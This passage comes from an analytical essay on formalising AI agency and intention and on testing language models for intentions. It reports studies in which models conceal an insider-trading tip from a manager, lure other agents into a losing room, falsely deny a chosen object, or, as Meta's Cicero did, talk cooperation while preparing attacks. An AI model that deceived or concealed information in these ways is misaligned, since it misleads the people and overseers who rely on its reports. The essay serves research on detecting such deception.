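So far the observer has known how the heater affects the room. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also lets the observer choose what the system believes about its surroundings. It combines a goal and an imagined environment in a *teleo-environment*, which produces the system's inputs and determines whether it has succeeded. An observer may attribute the goal and beliefs to a system if the system's policy gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once.

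They prove that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some teleo-environment. The proof uses a world in which any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. The thermostat, for example, would have to believe that one wrong switch would rule out success forever. This construction is the action-matching utility again, with a matching belief about the world. A policy that chooses at random can't be the only best one, because the deterministic policies it mixes would do equally well.

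Contrived beliefs can still make sense after the system receives new information. McGregor and colleagues show that if a goal and belief fit a system now, an updated version will fit it after its next action and observation. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that the system hasn't yet succeeded. This assumption is reasonable because only one success is needed, so the system has nothing left to gain in the cases where it has already succeeded.

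Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. The theorem shows that an observer can't do so just by checking whether some goal fits. But Orseau and colleagues also weigh goals by their prior probability, and the theorem doesn't rule out that approach. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the "one wrong switch" belief would often help to explain a real agent. Their framework can't rank it below a more natural belief, but they suggest that limits on a system's memory or computing power might eventually provide a ranking.

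*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) puts more weight on explanatory value, arguing that if describing an AI system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that the system is one. An action-matching utility provides no such evidence, because it explains nothing that the device description doesn't. The argument is more persuasive for a skilled game-playing program. But it supports only the claim that the system has *some* goal, because several goals can be equally useful for explaining the same behaviour, as in the war game.

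### Does relativity to a frame make agency trivial?

According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame specifies four things:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- which causal variables to use;
- what makes a goal meaningful;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

On this view, a preference for simple goals or maximum-entropy predictions is itself part of a frame, so it can't be a neutral way to choose between frames.

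The boundary also affects the rule that a utility shouldn't depend on the system's own actions. If the thermostat consists only of a sensor and a switch, electricity use happens outside it, so the utility can depend on the meter. If the system includes the heater, drawing electricity is one of its own actions, so under the rule the utility can't depend on the meter.

Being relative doesn't make a claim trivial. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements could have been false. But physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, and the paper offers no such rules for agency. It describes the commitments in a frame as arbitrary, does not yet define frames mathematically, and leaves open how to choose a frame.

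Stating the frame is therefore necessary but not enough, since a modeller can openly state a contrived one. If the frame lets the utility depend on the meter and the initial reading, all four thermostat policies get the maximum score, so a high score in that frame is not evidence about the device. If the utility depends only on whether the room is comfortable, the working thermostat scores 1 bit and the jammed heater scores 0. These scores are evidence about the two devices because they could have been different.

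Researchers could limit contrivance by fixing the frame before they examine a system and using the same frame for every system they compare. This would prevent them from choosing the variables to get a particular verdict, but different researchers could still choose different frames. A researcher interested in electricity use could decide in advance to look only at the meter, and would find that the jammed heater is goal-directed and the working thermostat is not.

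## Do the same problems arise in tests of language models?

Because behavioural intention needs no utility function, a tester can apply it to a trained system whose goals nobody knows. Ward and colleagues tried this on game-playing agents and on a language model. The tester still has to decide what counts as guaranteeing an outcome and what counts as a change of behaviour. (The calculations in this section are not from the literature unless the text credits them to a source.)

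Their first case was the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of each level. It still did so when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many places, did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

The negative verdict is weaker than the positive one, because an outcome can be one of several reasons for an agent's action. Suppose an agent values the coin and the end of the level at 1 each, and the effort of running there at −0.5. Running is worth 1.5. If the coin is guaranteed, staying put is worth only 1, so the agent still runs. It stops only if both outcomes are guaranteed, which makes staying put worth 2. The agent intends to get the coin, but a test that guarantees only the coin finds no change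 in its behavior. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they should check every minimal set of outcomes and that this isn't feasible. Even ten outcomes have 1,023 possible combinations.

### What GPT-4's replies seemed to show

The tests used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Current models may answer differently, but the tests show how the method works. In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical attention.

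In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. It therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In a longer version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", so "monkey" also counts as intended, as a means to "banana".

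In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but strangely refused when the user also claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge, because its behaviour changed once the user had it anyway.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The tester may have used the wrong causal model. Like Louis, who didn't recognise his uncle, GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text described until the user named the explosive. In that case, it didn't intend to teach anyone to make one. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the extra sentence changed its goals so that avoiding harm outweighed being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to give the user that knowledge.

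Under either explanation, the problem is that the extra sentence named the explosive and also guaranteed the knowledge. Two more prompts would separate these effects.

| | Explosive not named | Explosive named |
|---|---|---|
| User claims no knowledge | GPT-4 translated | Not reported |
| User claims to know the contents already | Not reported | GPT-4 refused |

If GPT-4 refused whenever the user named the explosive, the claim to know the contents would be irrelevant and the naive verdict would have no support. That result still wouldn't show whether GPT-4's beliefs or its goals had changed, because both explanations predict it.

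### When does a change of wording count as an intervention?

Ward and colleagues treat a change to the prompt as an intervention on the world. It is one in the banana test, where the outcome is that the user says a particular word, and the changed message contains that word. In the ambulance test, the user only claims that an ambulance is coming. GPT-4 could doubt the claim or infer something else from it, such as that the user has already spoken to a medical professional, so its reply depends on how it interprets the claim as well as on what it was trying to achieve.

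These tests also count a changed reply as a changed policy. But GPT-4 answered both prompts with the same parameters, so its full mapping from prompts to replies stayed the same. Its policy changed only if the tester counts the added sentence as part of the world rather than as something the model observes, as with the thermostat whose sensor reading a modeller left out.

Replies can also change by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, whatever the prompt says. Two replies will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and when they do, the test will detect an intention that isn't there. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* examined this effect in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, by measuring their preference between a true and a false answer before sampling.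 The sampling settings made the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases about one reply in five was false, and false replies occurred even when the model preferred the true answer. Comparing probabilities instead of single replies avoids this problem.

Finally, Ward and colleagues assume that the model has adapted if its reply differs in meaning. GPT-4's reply about the apple did differ from its first hint, since it praised apples and mentioned monkeys. Ward and colleagues count both replies as the same policy because both steer the user towards "banana". That is sensible, but the tester must already know GPT-4's aim to see that it hasn't changed, and the test was supposed to reveal that aim.

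### A program that reacts to one word

Suppose a gardening program replies "Move it into the shade" to any message containing the word "already", and "Water it" to every other message. A user writes that a basil plant is drooping and asks what to do, and the program replies "Water it". If the user adds "I've already watered it", the program recommends shade. Because its reply changes when the user guarantees that the plant has been watered, the program behaviourally intends the user to water the plant.

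A few control messages distinguish this program from one that responds to whether anyone has watered the plant.

| Added to the question | Purpose | Program that reacts to "already" | Program that responds to watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting point | Water | Water |
| "I've already watered it." | Guarantee the outcome | Shade | Shade |
| "I watered it an hour ago." | Paraphrase the guarantee | Water | Shade |
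| "It's already Tuesday." | Guarantee something irrelevant | Shade | Water |
| "I already know that nobody has watered it." | Keep the word, deny the outcome | Shade | Water |
| A soil sensor's reading of "wet" | Fix the outcome without mentioning it | Water | Shade |

If it is Tuesday, the program that reacts to "already" even counts as intending that it be Tuesday, because the behavioural definition, unlike the main one, doesn't require the system to have any influence on the outcome.

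Adding an irrelevant sentence to a model's reasoning shows how often the model changes its answer for no good reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured this by interrupting a model's reasoning at 240 points and adding one sentence. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred action 9.6% of the time. If a sentence guaranteeing an outcome changed the action in 12% of such cases, most of that effect could come from adding any sentence at all. The model was also more likely to follow a contrary sentence when it was less confident, so a fair comparison would use cases with similar confidence.

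Fixing an outcome without mentioning it is easier with systems that use tools. For example, a tester could ask an assistant to book a train, put a valid ticket in the user's files, and see whether the assistant stops when it finds the ticket. The assistant doesn't have to rely on what the user says, but it does have to look in the right place.

The tester should also decide in advance which changes would count. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) limits the model to six replies, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring, so no one has to judge whether two free-form replies mean the same thing. The researchers fix the expected reply before the model answers, hide it from the model, and count unnecessary changes as well as correct ones. A longer lookup table could still pass if its maker knew the controls, so the tester should keep some of them secret.

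### Can a tester change only one thing?

Controls for wording don't reveal whether a prompt changed a model's beliefs or its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why the two are hard to separate. We can often infer what an animal believes because we know what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to the table, it probably believes food is there. With a language model, we are unsure which goals to assume, if any, so we have to infer both goals and beliefs from the same behaviour.

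A model's apparent beliefs also depend heavily on the prompt. When researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it claimed to be Qwen. By contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard answering the President's questions in a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, it described the guard's posture and tone of voice as if writing a story. When the researchers told models to stop role-playing after such scenarios, the models almost always dropped the character.

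In conversation, an observer also has few actions to compare with a model's words. Someone who says a cupboard is empty and then takes food from it reveals what they believed. When a chatbot contradicts itself, the observer has only two conflicting statements and may not be able to tell which one the chatbot believes.

The paper suggests changing what the *target* believes. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, when it only wants to play outside. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

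### Intervention tests on newer models

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* applied this idea to Gemma and Qwen. The model plays Alpha, a trading program that has traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, receives a report on whether non-public information reached Alpha. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was on average 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when she did. The differences depended heavily on how the questions were worded. For positively worded questions they were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and for negatively worded ones only 8 points and 1 point.

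The prompts also differed in more than Amy's knowledge. The sentence that made Amy aware of the tip contained the word "already", so a program that reacts only to that word could have passed. The sentence also reminded the model that the information had arrived before it was public, which is what Alpha had to report, and that reminder could explain some of the effect. A follow-up experiment on the wording of Amy's belief was inconclusive.

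To match the definition of behavioural intention, the experiment would need another version in which the tester guarantees that Amy stays ignorant whatever Alpha reports, for instance because she will never read the report. If Alpha cared only about what Amy believes, it would then have no reason to conceal the tip. If it still concealed the tip, it would have some other reason or no reason at all.

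The same paper gives a reason not to infer a system's utility from its instructions. Its experiments gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns and varied whether concealment kept or lost the gains. A system pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment loses money. But the objective increased concealment in both conditions, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen on positively worded questions. This result is only exploratory because the models fell below the required standard on checks of whether they had understood the payoffs.

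In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in a game with four agents and four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth, the death room, loses a point. An agent alone with food gets 2 points, two who share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. One agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody instructs it to deceive. Over 392 games, the informed agent behaved deceptively 73% of the time, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. The paper's definition of deception is broader than the one in causal games because it includes staying silent.

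Telling all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room greatly reduced deception in six of the eight models. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the deception rate fell from 90% to 0%. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed the rate only in Claude Opus 5, where it fell from 100% to 76%.

The announcement also changed how the other agents behaved, so its direct effect on the informed agent is hard to isolate. Casey and colleagues think the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself. The informed agent may therefore have become honest because of their questions rather than the announcement itself. Telling only the informed agent, or only the others, would help separate these explanations. The announcement also led to more outright lies. False statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge were the main form of deception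 in 42 games, up from one, and in 39 of those 42 the informed agent denied knowing which room was the death room.

The game also shows why the choice of alternatives matters in a real experiment. Suppose the informed agent's utility is its score. If it lures another agent into the death room, the three remaining agents, including itself, can each take a food room, so it scores 2. If it is honest and everyone avoids the death room, two agents must share, so its average score is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. If it were guaranteed a room of its own, honesty would also score 2, so by this comparison it lures the other agent in order to have a room to itself.

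But the informed agent could also warn everyone and still claim a room for itself, which earns 2 without any outcome being guaranteed. Compared with that policy, luring another agent serves no intention. The alternative is realistic because informed agents got a food room to themselves in 91% of games, and the rate was similar for honest and deceptive behaviour. A direct test would reserve a food room for the informed agent and check whether it still deceived the others.

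In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2026) had models play Twenty Questions, with the model choosing an object and a player trying to identify it. They split the conversation into parallel branches and counted the model as deceptive if it denied its object in all of them. Under what they call existential framing, Qwen-3-235B did this 42.00% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 26.72%, while GPT-4o never did. The framing changes the model's incentives but doesn't guarantee an outcome, so the results show that context can produce false denials but don't identify their purpose.

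A game like this also needs evidence that the model has chosen something. When *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* told Gemma and Qwen to secretly choose one of ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the conversation stated the secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. A model that denies every possible object is inconsistent whether or not it has chosen one, but it is hiding a choice only if it has made one.

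Researchers can intervene inside the model instead of changing the prompt. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal representation of a belief the model had not selected consistently moved its final decision towards that belief. Such interventions are more useful for the belief clauses of deception than for intention, because they change what the model seems to believe without guaranteeing an outcome. They also wouldn't work on a lookup table. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a hypothetical huge table that stores a language model's replies. Some entries might look like strategic deception, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest.

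### Judging the design instead of the replies

Starace and colleagues avoid these tests by looking for intention in the reasons for an algorithm's design. On their account, the gardening program intends the user to water the basil only if its author wrote it for that purpose, whatever it does with the word "already". The verdict also stays the same when training ends, which isn't guaranteed under behavioural intention.

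This approach works less well for general-purpose language models. Nobody designed GPT-4 to make people say "banana", because that goal came from the prompt. GPT-4 therefore intends the outcome only if the prompt counts as part of the design. The same question arises for Alpha. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, an explicit instruction to leave out the source of the information increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with a prompt that gave only an objective and circumstances favouring concealment. Whoever wrote that instruction clearly designed the strategy, but concealment that occurs without the instruction has no such designer.

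Starace and colleagues discuss a harder case, Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest and trained its dialogue on a truthful subset of game data. But a filter rejected messages that would reveal hostile plans, so Cicero could talk about cooperation while preparing to attack. Starace and colleagues classify it as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, and say that deception wasn't the design goal. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with judging a system's intentions by what it was designed to do. One could reply that the filter was designed to conceal plans, but then the answer depends on whether we judge by the purpose of the filter or of the whole system.

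Design-level intention also requires evidence about why people built a system as they did. Starace and colleagues ignore researchers' stated aims when grading the risk of deception research, partly because nobody can verify those aims on a large scale. The reasons behind an algorithm's design can be just as hard to verify.
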